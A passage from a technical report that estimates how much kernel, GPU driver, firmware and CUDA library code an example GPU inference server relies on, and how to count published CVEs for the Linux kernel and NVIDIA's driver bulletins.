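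The same tests in Linux containers executed 90,595 kernel lines, 43% more. The kernel does extra work to isolate a container, and much of the extra code was conditional branches inside functions that ordinary programs also use. Google's gVisor handles most of a program's kernel requests in a separate user-space process, but it executed slightly more host kernel code than the containers did. The container on the example server therefore probably adds to the kernel code in use, even though its purpose is to protect the host.

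These percentages don't carry over directly to an inference server. *MultiK* (2019), which describes a way to give each application its own reduced kernel, reports that the Apache web server and the ImageMagick image editor share only about 20% of the kernel code they use. An inference server's kernel does different work, such as managing GPU memory, so the server's operator would have to trace it separately.

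A trace also records only normal operation, but an attacker can do things that the normal workload never does. Kurmus and colleagues therefore started from the system calls, which programs use to make requests of the kernel, and followed every function that each call could lead to, stopping wherever the kernel checks for administrator rights. They found that an unprivileged program could reach 2.4 million lines of Ubuntu's kernel, or 40%, although the web server had executed only a few percent of the kernel's functions. They add that rarely used code is more likely to contain flaws because fewer users encounter and report its bugs. If they are right, removing code that the workload never runs improves security more than its lack of use would suggest.

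### Kroah-Hartman's estimate

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, has estimated several times how much of the kernel's code is in use. In his slides *Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (2023), he puts Linux 6.5 at 36.78 million lines and the part "you use" at 5% to 10% of that, or about 1.8 to 3.7 million lines.

At a conference in China in August 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman said that Linux has 38 million lines of code, of which his laptop uses about 1.5 million and a phone about 4 million. The figures come from *Don't panic! It's only 60 Linux CVE security bulletins a week*, a ZDNet article that a forum user reposted. Posting as gregkh (2024), Kroah-Hartman called the article a good summary of his talk.

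The best available server figure comes from an attendee, Borrelli (2024), whose *Linus Torvalds & Greg Kroah-Hartman at Kubecon China 2024* lists about 1.5 million lines for a server, 2 million for a desktop or laptop and 4 million for a phone. The laptop figure differs from the one in ZDNet's quotation by half a million, so all of these numbers are best read as rough estimates. It makes sense that the server figure is the lowest, because Kroah-Hartman, in an interview for TFiR's *Linux Remains the Foundation Powering Kubernetes Revolution*, describes server hardware as a network card, a storage card, memory and perhaps a GPU, whereas a phone needs 300 to 350 drivers.

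He doesn't explain how he arrived at the numbers, so it is less clear what "use" means here. They probably don't cover everything in a general-purpose build. In the slides for *CVEs are alive, but do not panic!*, he puts Android's common kernel at 3.6 million lines even without drivers, more than twice his server estimate of 1.5 million. That estimate is closer to the tailored Ubuntu kernel, which had 0.9 million lines when Linux was much smaller. "Use" most plausibly means the code that one machine needs for its own hardware and work.

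The estimates suggest that growth in the kernel source tree has little effect on how much code an individual machine needs. According to *Greg Kroah-Hartman Tells Google's Kubernetes Team How to Go Faster*, a report of a 2016 talk, Linux 4.6 had 21.4 million lines, of which a laptop or PC needed 1.4 million. By 2024 the tree had grown by more than three quarters, but Kroah-Hartman's estimate for a laptop had risen by only about 100,000 lines. If he used the same method both times, nearly all the new code was for hardware and features that his laptop doesn't have.

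### Line counts for the example server

The host kernel's size ranges from 1.5 million lines, Kroah-Hartman's estimate for a server, to 30.5 million lines of code, cloc's count for the whole source tree. The lower figure suits an operator who has built a kernel for their machine. An operator who installs a distribution's standard kernel should also count the modules it can load on demand. Ubuntu's build had 6.1 million lines in 2012, and Tom's Hardware reports that the source tree doubled in size between 2015 and 2025. If distributions still compile a similar share of the tree, a standard kernel today has more than 10 million lines.

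The range for the GPU driver is much narrower. The core driver, the Linux interface of nvidia.ko and the memory module nvidia-uvm.ko total about 0.64 million lines. The shared libraries, the display code and the rest of the interface layer bring the total to 0.94 million. Both figures are for version 580, but the example server runs version 595.

Boot firmware is harder to count because server makers generally don't publish its source code. Drean and colleagues put coreboot, a minimal open-source alternative, at 200,000 lines. That gives a rough idea of scale, but the firmware on this server may well be larger.

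| Component | Lines of source code | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program | Not counted | Source is public, so an operator can run cloc on the installed version |
| CUDA libraries | None public | Measured in bytes |
| Container runtime | Not counted | Source is public, as for the inference program |
| Host kernel | 1.5 to 30.5 million | Estimated code in use on a server, up to all code in the Linux 7.2-rc1 tree |
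| GPU kernel driver | 0.64 to 0.94 million | Main parts of nvidia.ko and nvidia-uvm.ko, up to all published source |
| GPU firmware | None public | Measured in bytes |
| Boot firmware | Not counted (coreboot: 0.2 million) | Figure for a minimal open-source alternative, not this server's own firmware |
| Baseboard management controller | Not counted | Depends on whether the maker publishes its firmware |
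| Network cards | None for the firmware | Drivers in the Linux tree are part of the host kernel's count |

The choice of counting rule also changes the GPU driver's share of the code. The driver makes up at most 3% of the combined driver and kernel code if the kernel count includes the whole Linux tree, and 30% to 38% if it includes only the code that a server is estimated to use. The higher share is probably an overestimate, because it compares all or most of NVIDIA's source with only the used part of Linux. To correct it, an operator would have to trace both on the same workload.

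## Measuring firmware and libraries without source code

NVIDIA publishes no source code for its GPU firmware or for most of its CUDA libraries, so outsiders cannot count the lines of code. Anyone who installs them can still measure the compiled files in bytes, but file size alone is a poor measure of code. In NVIDIA's 2022 firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources, only a quarter of the bytes were instructions.

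### What a compiled file contains

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and packs them into a file with other material. Most compiled files on Linux use the ELF format, which divides the file into sections and includes a table of their names, types and sizes. The text section holds the instructions. Data sections hold what the program reads or changes while it runs, such as default values, messages and tables of chip settings. Other sections can hold digital signatures, function names or debugging information. The standard command readelf prints the section table without running the program.

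File size can therefore change a good deal while the code stays the same. A vendor may add a table for a new chip, remove the function names or compress part of the contents. Some sections reserve memory for the running program but take up no space in the file.

Line counters don't work on files distributed without source code. Debian, a Linux distribution, automatically counts the lines in its source packages, and its *File* page for NVIDIA driver 550.163.01 lists 2,039,009 lines of shell script. That figure is almost certainly wrong. NVIDIA's installer is a script followed by a large block of compressed binary data, and the counter most likely counted the binary data as script.

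### The section table of the 2022 firmware

The blog threedots.ovh published the full section table of the GSP firmware in driver 515.43.04, the release with which NVIDIA first opened its kernel modules. The table gives sizes in hexadecimal. The main text section is 0x944000 bytes long, which is 2,372 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 9,715,712 bytes. Converting the other entries in the same way gives this breakdown of a file of about 40.1 million bytes:

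| Section | Bytes | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | 28,954,624 | 72% |
| Main text | 9,715,712 | 24% |
| Main read-only data | 1,167,360 | 3% |
| All other sections | About 260,000 | Under 1% |

The file supports four families of GPU, and some of its small sections are named after a single family. Those sections contain only about 52,000 bytes of instructions in total, so threedots.ovh concludes that the families share most of the code. The main text section may still include functions that only one family uses. The section's name wouldn't show this, and such functions are hard to identify because NVIDIA removed the function names from the file.

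An older version of the firmware shows how easily the text section can be mismeasured. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Gsp.bin in the installer. what is?*, a user posted the sections of the firmware from driver 465.19.01. The main text section takes up 10.1 million of the 41.7 million bytes, again 24%. The large data block takes up 30.7 million bytes and is labelled as read-only data, whereas in 515.43.04 it is labelled as ordinary data.

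The label matters because the common `size` command, in its default format, includes read-only data in its "text" figure. It would report about 41 million bytes of text for the older firmware and 11 million for the newer one. An analyst relying on those figures would conclude that NVIDIA had removed almost three quarters of the code, when the instructions had shrunk by 4%.

A text section can also leave out code. According to threedots.ovh, NVIDIA's closed kernel driver contains the firmware for several other processors on the GPU. The driver only copies that firmware to the GPU, so it is data to the main processor. The 29 million bytes of data in the GSP firmware may include programs for other processors too, so 9.7 million bytes is best read as the code that the GSP itself runs.

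### Code that moved from the host to the GPU

NVIDIA's driver used to run entirely on the server's main processor. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reproduces an explanation from NVIDIA that describes the current driver as one program in two parts. One part runs on the main processor and the other on the GSP, and they communicate through remote procedure calls, which let one processor run a function on the other.

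The file sizes in the 2022 release show how much code moved from the kernel driver to the GSP firmware. The main precompiled part was 44 MB in the closed driver and 6.3 MB in the open one, according to threedots.ovh. The open driver works only with the GSP, whose firmware was 39 MB.

| Where the code runs | Closed driver with the GSP turned off | Open driver |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | 44 MB | 6.3 MB |
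| GSP | None | 39 MB |
| Total | 44 MB | 45.3 MB |

Counting only the host code would show an 86% reduction in trusted software, but with firmware included the total rose by 3%. The two totals are close partly by coincidence, because the closed driver also supports older GPUs that have no GSP, and both totals include data. Even so, most of what disappeared from the host has a counterpart in the firmware.

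NVIDIA's GSP firmware is about 60 times as large as the GPU firmware for its embedded Xavier chips, mainly because the GSP firmware does work that a driver would otherwise do. The Xavier chips use a separate driver that needs no GSP, and the firmware files threedots.ovh lists for that driver total about 650 KB.

A server running the closed driver may have both copies of this code. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's driver manual, Turing and later GPUs use the firmware by default, although the closed driver can run without it. Unless the operator turns the GSP off, the server has the 44 MB object in its kernel and the firmware on its GPUs, but much of the host copy stays idle.

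That choice may be disappearing. In NVIDIA's *Index of /compute/cuda/repos/debian13/x86_64*, a directory of packages for Debian 13, the package with the closed kernel driver is 89 MB in version 610. In version 615, from September 2026, the package of the same name is 128 KB, about the same size as packages in the directory that just refer to others. NVIDIA has evidently emptied it, but gives no reason there. The package with the open driver stayed at 15 to 17 MB throughout the year. An operator who installs a current driver from this directory therefore appears to get the open modules, and with them the GSP firmware.

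### Converting bytes to lines

To compare the firmware with the kernel, we need a rate of bytes per line. We can estimate this rate from NVIDIA's open driver, because its source and compiled form are both public and the firmware comes from the same code base. In 2022 the driver's source had about 1 million lines, and its main compiled object was 6.3 MB, or 6.6 million bytes if the listing counts a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. That gives 6.6 bytes per line. At this rate, the firmware's 9.7 million bytes of instructions are equivalent to about 1.5 million lines of source.

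The calculation has several sources of error, some of which would raise the estimate and some of which would lower it.

The largest error probably comes from counting bytes in the object file that aren't instructions. Its 6.6 million bytes include data and the information needed to link it into a program, whereas the firmware's 9.7 million bytes are nearly all instructions. If only half of the object file is instructions, the rate falls to 3.3 bytes per line and the estimate doubles to 2.9 million lines.

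The million lines include source that isn't in the object. NVIDIA compiles the display code into a separate 1.8 MB object, and the installer compiles the Linux interface layer separately for each kernel. In the 2025 breakdown of the source, the core driver and the shared libraries together had roughly 650,000 lines. Using only those lines raises the rate to 10 bytes per line and lowers the estimate to just under 1 million lines.

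Register definitions and code left out of the build add source lines but few or no instructions. If the firmware's hidden source has a different proportion of these lines than the open driver's source does, the driver's rate doesn't apply to the firmware.

**Instruction sets.** The host object contains x86 instructions, which vary in length, while the GSP runs RISC-V instructions. threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* describes a 2021 firmware file without mentioning RISC-V's two-byte instructions, which suggests that every instruction in the file takes four bytes. If the same is true of the 2022 file, its main text section contains about 2.4 million instructions. The same source code could compile to more or fewer bytes on x86.

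**Compiler settings.** A compiler that optimises for speed often copies a short function into every place that uses it, which makes the program larger. One that optimises for size avoids this. NVIDIA has not said which settings it uses for the firmware.

The Ubuntu kernel that Kurmus and colleagues measured provides an independent check. Its functions contain 6.08 million lines of source, and its compiled output is 73 megabytes, or 12 bytes per line. This rate is probably too high here because the compiled output includes data and the line count leaves out source lines outside functions.

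| Calibration | Bytes per line | Lines in the 2022 firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's kernel, 2012 | 12 | 0.8 million |
| Open driver's main object, core and shared source only | 10 | 1.0 million |
| Open driver's main object, all source | 6.6 | 1.5 million |
| The same, if half the object is instructions | 3.3 | 2.9 million |

A reasonable estimate for NVIDIA's closed GPU code is one to three million lines. Even the low end is about the size of the open driver's entire published source (0.94 million lines), so counting only the public source probably misses at least half of NVIDIA's GPU software.

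Better measurements could narrow the range. An analyst could compile the open modules, read the size of the text section from the result's section table, and divide it by the number of lines the compiler processed. Compiling the processor-independent parts for both x86 and RISC-V would show how much the instruction set affects this ratio. The firmware's settings and hidden source would remain unknown.

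### The firmware in current drivers

The 2022 figures are now history, because NVIDIA releases new firmware with every driver. The interface between driver and firmware isn't stable either, so the two have to match. The published sizes since 2021 do not all measure the same thing:

| Driver | Size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 465.19.01 (2021) | 41.7 million bytes | One file |
| Mid-2021 release | 34 MB | One file |
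| 515.43.04 (2022) | 40.1 million bytes | One file for four GPU families |
| 535 (2023) | 62 MB | Files for Turing, Ampere and Ada |
| 550.163.01 | 60.7 MB | All files, unpacked |
| 595 (2026) | 71 MB | All files, compressed |
| 610 (May 2026) | 81 MB | All files, compressed |
| 615 (September 2026) | 73 MB | All files, compressed |
| 620 (November 2026) | 60 MB | All files, compressed |

Debian lists the firmware for driver 550.163.01 as 36.3 MB compressed and 60.7 MB unpacked. The example server runs version 595, for which the directory gives only the compressed size. The firmware package for version 580 has almost exactly the same compressed size as the one for 595 and unpacks to about 106 million bytes, so the 595 firmware probably unpacks to about the same size.

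NVIDIA now ships separate firmware files named after GPU architectures, and its manual explains that one file can support several architectures. Code that the architectures share may appear in more than one file, so the firmware's code hasn't necessarily more than doubled since 2022. Each GPU in the example server loads only one of the files, so the server runs less than the whole package. The operator can find the files in /lib/firmware/nvidia, under the driver version number, and run readelf on the right one. But if NVIDIA has packed the whole program into a single section, the table will no longer separate instructions from data.

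Package sizes also changed during 2026 in ways that make them hard to interpret. The GSP package shrank by a quarter between May and November, but the directory doesn't show why. NVIDIA might have removed support for some GPUs, stored shared parts only once or compressed the files better. In the same directory, NVIDIA's GPU monitoring package shrank from 382 MB in July to 4.8 MB in September, while new packages of 188 MB and 46 MB appeared for parts of the same tool. Most of the code had evidently moved to other packages.

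Starting the GSP also requires programs other than the GSP firmware. *gpu*, a 2025 set of Linux patches by Courbot, an NVIDIA engineer, prepares three programs for Ampere GPUs. One of them, Booter, runs on the GPU's security processor because only code with its level of privilege may load anything onto the GSP. Booter loads a bootloader, which checks and loads the GSP firmware. Before any of this, the driver runs another program from the graphics card's BIOS. The additional programs are small compared with the main firmware. Phoronix puts all the other signed NVIDIA files in the Linux firmware collection at a few megabytes. But an inventory that lists only the largest file would omit the code that controls whether that file can run.

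The Linux firmware collection is public and covers every vendor, but its NVIDIA files serve the drivers in the Linux source tree rather than the driver on the example server. Arch Linux's *linux-firmware-nvidia 20261019-1* (2026) lists an installed size of 104.0 MB for all of these files and a download size of 99.3 MB. Because the two sizes are so close, the installed files are almost certainly compressed too, which would make the firmware that a GPU receives larger than the listed size.

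In 2023, the GSP firmware for three NVIDIA generations took up 62 MB, while Phoronix put all of AMD's GPU firmware, covering more than a decade of chips, at 80 MB. By March 2026, AMD's set had grown to about 97 million bytes, including firmware for some AI processors other than GPUs. It compresses to about a sixth of that size, probably because many of the files are near-copies for related chips. A server with AMD accelerators loads only the few files for that accelerator model. AMD probably keeps more of its driver on the host, so comparing the two companies by host code alone would favour NVIDIA.

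### CUDA libraries

The CUDA libraries on the example server are many times larger than the GPU firmware. NVIDIA's package lists give these sizes, mostly for CUDA 13 and driver 595:

| Library | Purpose | Compressed, million bytes | Unpacked, million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA runtime | Starting work on the GPU | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Driver's compute libraries | Passing requests to the kernel driver, compiling GPU code | 80 | 428 |
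| NCCL | Moving data between GPUs | 190 | 229 |
| cuBLAS | Matrix arithmetic | About 375 | Not listed |
| cuDNN | Neural-network operations | About 429 | Not listed |

The figure for the driver's compute libraries comes from NVIDIA's package list for driver 595.58.03, and the figures for NCCL and the CUDA runtime come from its list for CUDA 13.1. The total is over 1.4 billion bytes, 14 times the estimate for the GSP firmware, even with cuBLAS and cuDNN counted at their compressed sizes.

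Much of a library such as cuBLAS is code for the GPU. The library contains many versions of the same operation, because the fastest way to multiply two matrices depends on their size, the number format and the GPU generation. NVIDIA compiles these versions in advance and stores them inside the library. The host's tools treat them as data, so readelf would report a small text section next to a very large block of other content.

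Package sizes hint at how large the GPU part is. In December 2026, the package directory listed the standard cuDNN package for CUDA 13 at 409 MB and a second version at 99 MB. The second version has "jit" in its name, which indicates that it compiles code just in time. If the two otherwise do the same job, about three quarters of the standard package is GPU code compiled in advance. The CUDA 12 versions differ even more, at 498 MB and 48 MB.

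A server uses only a fraction of this code. Its eight GPUs belong to one generation, so the code for other generations never runs. In packages from March 2026, cuBLAS takes up 438 MB for CUDA 12 and 362 MB for CUDA 13, probably in part because CUDA 13 no longer supports three older generations. A language model also needs only some of the operations in each library, and only for certain matrix sizes and number formats.

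NVIDIA's cuobjdump command lists the GPU code inside a library, so an operator can add up the code for each GPU generation. Another NVIDIA command, nvprune, can remove the code for unneeded generations from some kinds of library file. Neither command identifies the operations that a particular model needs. To find those, the operator would have to record which GPU functions run while the model answers requests. Like the kernel traces of the web server, that record would cover only normal operation.

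The part of CUDA that communicates with the kernel driver is the user-mode driver, libcuda, which Debian packages separately from the other compute libraries. In version 595, the libcuda package is 6.4 MB, less than a tenth of the compressed size of all the compute libraries together. An analyst studying how the weights reach the GPU should start with libcuda, since the serving program uses cuBLAS and cuDNN only once it starts calculating.

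### Boot firmware, management controllers and network cards

Server makers usually distribute boot firmware as an image of the flash chip on the motherboard. The image is as large as the chip, even if much of the chip is empty, so its size is only an upper limit on the space the code takes up there. The makers also typically compress the programs in the image. To measure the code, an operator has to unpack the image, separate the programs and add up their text sections. Most boot programs use the PE file format instead of ELF, but PE has a comparable section table.

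The image for a baseboard management controller often contains a complete small operating system, with a Linux kernel, a web server for remote administration and many libraries in a compressed file system. The same steps work on this image. If the maker builds on the open-source OpenBMC and publishes its changes, the operator may also be able to count lines of source code. Most of the drivers in such an image would again be unused, so the totals need the same caution as those for the host kernel.

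Network cards also store their firmware on a flash chip, and the maker's update file gives an upper limit on the firmware's size. An analyst can learn more from the file only if the maker has not encrypted it.

### What nobody can measure from outside

An encrypted image has a total size but no readable section table. Compressing a file is a quick test for encryption, because encrypted data looks random and hardly shrinks. Data that is already compressed hardly shrinks either, so the test only shows that some part of the file can't be measured directly.

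| Package | Compressed size as a share of unpacked size |
|---|---|
| Driver's compute libraries, 595 | 19% |
| GSP firmware, 550 | 60% |
| GSP firmware, 580 | 71% |
| NCCL 2.29 | 83% |

The packages may use different compression methods, so small differences mean little. NCCL's source is public, so its 83% is probably because NVIDIA compresses, rather than encrypts, the GPU code inside the library. The GSP firmware is harder to judge. It can't have been fully encrypted in 2021, because the forum user who listed its sections also extracted a lot of readable text from it. But ordinary programs usually compress to less than half their size, so a considerable part of the newer files is probably already compressed or encrypted, and a count of their instructions could be far too low.

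Some code isn't in any file. A processor normally starts with instructions in read-only memory, which the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip. Gu and colleagues note that some of the closed parts behind NVIDIA's confidential mode exist only inside the GPU. They inferred the roles of those parts from messages, but you can't tell from the messages how much code produced them.

Microcode, the low-level instructions inside the main processor, is partly in the same position. Intel and AMD publish updates as files, but an update replaces only some of the microcode, and the rest stays in the chip. Drean and colleagues treated microcode as hardware and left it out of their count for Argos, which is sensible as long as both sides of a comparison do the same.

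### Byte counts for the example server

The table covers only packages and files that an operator can download, so it omits code in read-only memory.

| Component | Bytes | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program | Not measured | Source is public, so lines are the better measure |
| CUDA libraries | More than 1.4 billion | Five libraries, two of them at compressed size; much of it GPU code |
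| Container runtime | About 8 million, compressed | NVIDIA's Container Toolkit only, without Docker |
| Host kernel | Not measured | Source is public |
| GPU kernel driver | About 9.4 million, probably compressed | Compiled open modules of driver 610 |
| GPU firmware | About 106 million | All GSP files, estimated from driver 580; the 2022 file had 9.7 million bytes of main text |
| Boot firmware | Not measured | Size of the flash image is an upper limit |
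| Baseboard management controller | Not measured | Size of the flash image is an upper limit |
| Network cards | Not measured | Size of the update file is an upper limit |

The entry for the GPU kernel driver comes from Arch Linux's *nvidia-open 610.43.03-9* (2026), whose download and installed sizes are again almost equal. The rows are not comparable enough to add up. The CUDA libraries would make up most of the total because they include matrix routines for GPUs that the server doesn't have, and the firmware that controls access to GPU memory would look minor. Byte counts are more useful for tracking one component over time, provided the analyst measures the same sections of the same file in each version and checks whether code has moved to another component.

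## Counting published vulnerabilities for each component

Anyone can add up the CVEs in the inventory from public records, but a count is useful only if it comes with the rule for which flaws get a CVE, the period covered and the filter applied. The Linux kernel project and NVIDIA follow different rules, and the counts for both rose sharply in 2026.

### From a flaw to a CVE

A CVE numbering authority is an organisation that is authorised to assign CVEs, usually for its own products. NVIDIA is the authority for its drivers and firmware, and the Linux kernel project has been the authority for the kernel since early 2024.

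Somebody who finds a flaw in an NVIDIA driver reports it to the company's product security team. According to NVIDIA's *Report a Security Vulnerability*, the report should include the product and version, the type of flaw, steps to reproduce it, code that demonstrates it and its possible impact. NVIDIA then fixes the flaw, releases a new driver and publishes a security bulletin that lists the flaws the release fixes. It also publishes a CVE record for each flaw.

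GCVE's *CVE-2025-23288* (2025) reproduces one such record in a public database. NVIDIA reserved the number on 14 January 2025 and published the record on 2 August, 200 days later. Authorities can reserve numbers in batches, so the reservation date may not be when someone found the flaw. The record lists how the flaw was discovered as "UNKNOWN".

The year in a CVE number is also an unreliable guide to when the vulnerability was published. CVE-2025-33221 appears in NVIDIA's May 2026 *Security Bulletin*, released on 19 May, and NVIDIA published the CVE record on 26 May.

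The Linux kernel project normally assigns a CVE number to a vulnerability after fixing it. According to the kernel documentation, the project's CVE team reviews the fixes that have reached a stable version, assigns numbers to those that might affect security, and announces the numbers on a public mailing list. Each record identifies the fix by its commit, the entry for that change in the source code's history, so anyone can look up which files it changed.

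People used to report many kernel flaws privately so that developers could prepare a fix under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the project now handles flaws found with AI through its public process, without an embargo, because several people tend to find the same bug at about the same time. A kernel flaw can therefore be public for a while before any CVE count includes it.

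### Two policies on what gets a number

The kernel's CVE team assigns CVE numbers liberally because it reasons that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this often isn't evident when a developer fixes it. The team calls itself "overly cautious", and users can contact it if they think it has missed a fix. Only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel can dispute a CVE.

The team does not judge whether a flaw matters to a particular user, because it doesn't know which parts of the kernel that user runs. It also assigns no CVEs for kernel versions that the project no longer supports, or for flaws that a distribution introduced with its own changes. An operator who runs a distribution's kernel has to get those CVEs from the distributor.

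This policy quickly made the kernel project one of the largest issuers of CVEs. The project went from issuing none to ranking third among all issuers in 2024 and first in 2025, according to a post by Greg Kroah-Hartman quoted in LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* (2025).

NVIDIA discloses flaws in its drivers in batches, several months apart. One bulletin can cover the Windows driver, the Linux driver, GPU firmware and vGPU, the software that lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Other products have separate bulletins, so an operator who reads only the driver bulletins would miss their flaws. NVIDIA's *2025 Bulletins* (2025) include one for Triton, its inference program, and its September 2025 *Security Bulletin* covers the management controllers in DGX and HGX servers.

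### A procedure for counting

Five steps turn the public records into a number for one component:

1. Collect the records from the organisation that assigned them.
2. Remove duplicates by CVE number, and drop the records that the authority later rejected.
3. Filter by operating system and product.
4. Assign each flaw to the component that contains the faulty code.
5. Keep the date of the fix or the bulletin.

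Distributors and computer makers create duplicates by republishing the same flaws. For example, after NVIDIA's January 2026 *Security Bulletin*, Amazon issued separate notices for individual driver packages in its Linux distribution, and adding them up would count one flaw several times. Rejected records are a smaller problem. The kernel team rejected 254 of the first 10,000 numbers it used.

The third step removes products that the server doesn't run. *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (Canada's Cyber Centre, 2026) warns of flaws in Triton, but the example server runs SGLang, so they don't count. Flaws in vGPU software don't count either, because the server doesn't run any.

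Computer makers apply this kind of filter to their own products. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* lists only five of the flaws in the May 2026 bulletin, because it covers only Dell's client PCs. An analyst who mistook that notice for the full bulletin would miss most of the flaws that affect a Linux server.

For the kernel, software can do the fourth step. In a reply on a security mailing list, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Greg KH, 2026), Kroah-Hartman recommends comparing the files that each fix changed with the files that go into one's own kernel. He writes that about 10% of the CVEs remain on a normal system.

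NVIDIA's records don't point to source files, so an analyst has to identify the component from the wording of each description. "Unified Virtual Memory" refers to nvidia-uvm.ko, which is part of the GPU kernel driver. A description that names only the "display driver" is ambiguous, because the GPU firmware and some user-space libraries come in the same release. It is safest to count such a flaw under the kernel driver and mark it as uncertain.

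Vulnerabilities in bulletins that cover a whole server are even harder to assign to components. NVIDIA lists one such bulletin from January 2024, with 11 CVEs for the DGX H100 and A100, which are eight-GPU servers like the one in this example. An analyst would have to read each CVE record to decide whether it belongs to the boot firmware, the management controller or something else.

### NVIDIA's driver bulletins since October 2025

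Applied to four of NVIDIA's bulletins, the procedure gives these counts:

| Bulletin | All flaws | vGPU | Windows only | Linux | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 28 January 2026 | 5 | Not separated | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 19 May 2026 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 30 September 2026 | 114 | 16 | Not separated | Not separated | 98 |

NVIDIA's October 2025 *Security Bulletin* is the easiest to sort. Four descriptions name only the Linux driver, one names both Windows and Linux, and one concerns the vGPU manager.

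NVIDIA's January bulletin covers five CVEs, but one machine-readable copy of it contains only two. One of these is in an audio driver for Windows. GCVE's record for CVE-2025-33218 also names the Windows driver. Amazon's notices imply that at least one of the other three affects Linux.

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws in the May bulletin, whereas Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) counts 15. The higher figure is more reliable because Cybersecurity Help gives a CVE number and description for every flaw, while TechRadar does not list the ones it counted.

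TechRadar also tells Linux users to install version 590.48.01 or newer, but NVIDIA's bulletin gives 595.71.05 as the first safe version in the 595 series. An operator running 595.58.03 who relied on TechRadar would wrongly conclude that the server no longer had the flaws.

Four of the 15 descriptions name only the Linux driver, and two name both Windows and Linux. TechRadar reports that three more of the flaws affect Linux, which brings the total affecting Linux to nine. One of the three is in access to GPU resources and also affects Windows, and the other two are in Unified Virtual Memory.

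Three flaws remain hard to classify. Cybersecurity Help places one in "the kernel driver" and another in "a kernel module", without naming the operating system. Dell's notice lists the first flaw with the four known to affect Windows, and lists none that affect only Linux. The first flaw therefore probably affects Windows, but it could affect Linux as well. The third flaw is in the management of Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that splits one GPU into isolated partitions. The faulty code could be in the driver or in the firmware.

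Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 114 flaws for September, 98 of them in the display driver. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the same numbers and assigns the other 16 to vGPU. Security NEXT mentions the kernel-mode parts of the Windows and Linux drivers and the firmware, but neither outlet breaks down the 98. Doing so requires going through the bulletin's entries one at a time.

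Excluding known vGPU flaws, the earlier bulletins from October, January and May list 23 driver flaws, of which 15 to 20 affect Linux. If the same share holds for September, 64 to 85 of its 98 flaws affect Linux. This estimate is rough and weakly supported, because the September bulletin lists more than four times as many driver flaws as the other three together, and the share affecting Linux may be different.

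### Kernel CVEs per release

Kroah-Hartman has published a graph of CVEs per kernel version. According to TechSpot (2026), versions 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 each, and the number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with Linux 7.2.

The graph counts the vulnerabilities that developers fixed in each Linux version. When somebody asked Kroah-Hartman whether it did, he answered "Fixed", according to the forum user unclestephen (2026), in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз*. A flaw fixed in Linux 7.2 may have been in the kernel for 15 years. TechSpot instead describes these as vulnerabilities that researchers spotted in each version, which could suggest that Linux 7.2 is three times as flawed as its predecessors.

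Annual totals show the same rise. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) cites a table that Kroah-Hartman posted on 30 November, which lists 2,667 CVEs for 2025 and 9,787 for 2026, 3.7 times as many with a month of 2026 left.

When the team had used its first 10,000 numbers, Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, explained that "year" in its table meant the year developers fixed the bug. The later table probably follows the same rule. That would explain why the figure for 2025 rose from 2,421 in the older table to 2,667 in the newer one, as the team kept assigning numbers to bugs fixed in 2025. The total for 2026 is likely to grow in the same way.

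The older table also shows that a low count does not necessarily mean few vulnerabilities. It lists 2 CVEs for 2019, 17 for 2020 and 732 for 2021. The counts for 2019 and 2020 are low because the team that assigns the kernel's CVE numbers only began work in 2024 and has assigned few to older fixes.

Publication dates are even less reliable. Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, pointed out that the kernel project had published 432 CVEs in 31 hours, between the morning of 19 July and the afternoon of 20 July. Kroah-Hartman replied that the fixes had been waiting for review for weeks. He had spent six weeks at conferences and on holiday, then caught up with the queue over a weekend. A plot of CVEs by publication date would therefore show a spike in July caused by one reviewer's schedule.

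### Why the numbers rose in 2026

The kernel's CVE count may have risen because developers wrote worse code, the CVE team changed its standards, or people found more of the existing flaws.

New code can't explain much of the rise. The source tree grew by only 1.3% between Linux 7.1 and Linux 7.2-rc1, and a sudden collapse in code quality would mostly cause flaws in recent versions. The team's broad standard doesn't explain the rise either, because it already applied when each version had about 500 CVEs.

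There is strong evidence that people are finding more flaws, mostly with AI tools. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the kernel's private security list. Two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten, which Tarreau attributes to worthless AI-generated reports. From the beginning of 2026, it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Different people using similar tools also began to report the same bug, which Tarreau says had never happened before. These duplicates add to the maintainers' work but not to the CVE count, because the team assigns CVE numbers to fixes.

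Some CVE records credit AI directly. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* mentions records of flaws that AI-assisted analysis found and Intel's security team confirmed. The four that unclestephen identifies are all in Intel's graphics driver.

Kroah-Hartman's slides for a talk in December fit the same explanation. According to Rupture Brief Tech, kernel changes rose by 40% over 2025, while bug fixes tripled. Under a policy that gives a CVE to any fix that might matter, tripling the fixes should roughly triple the CVEs, even if the average fix is no more serious than before. The slides also show a 500% rise in "security fixes", but Kroah-Hartman did not define the term.

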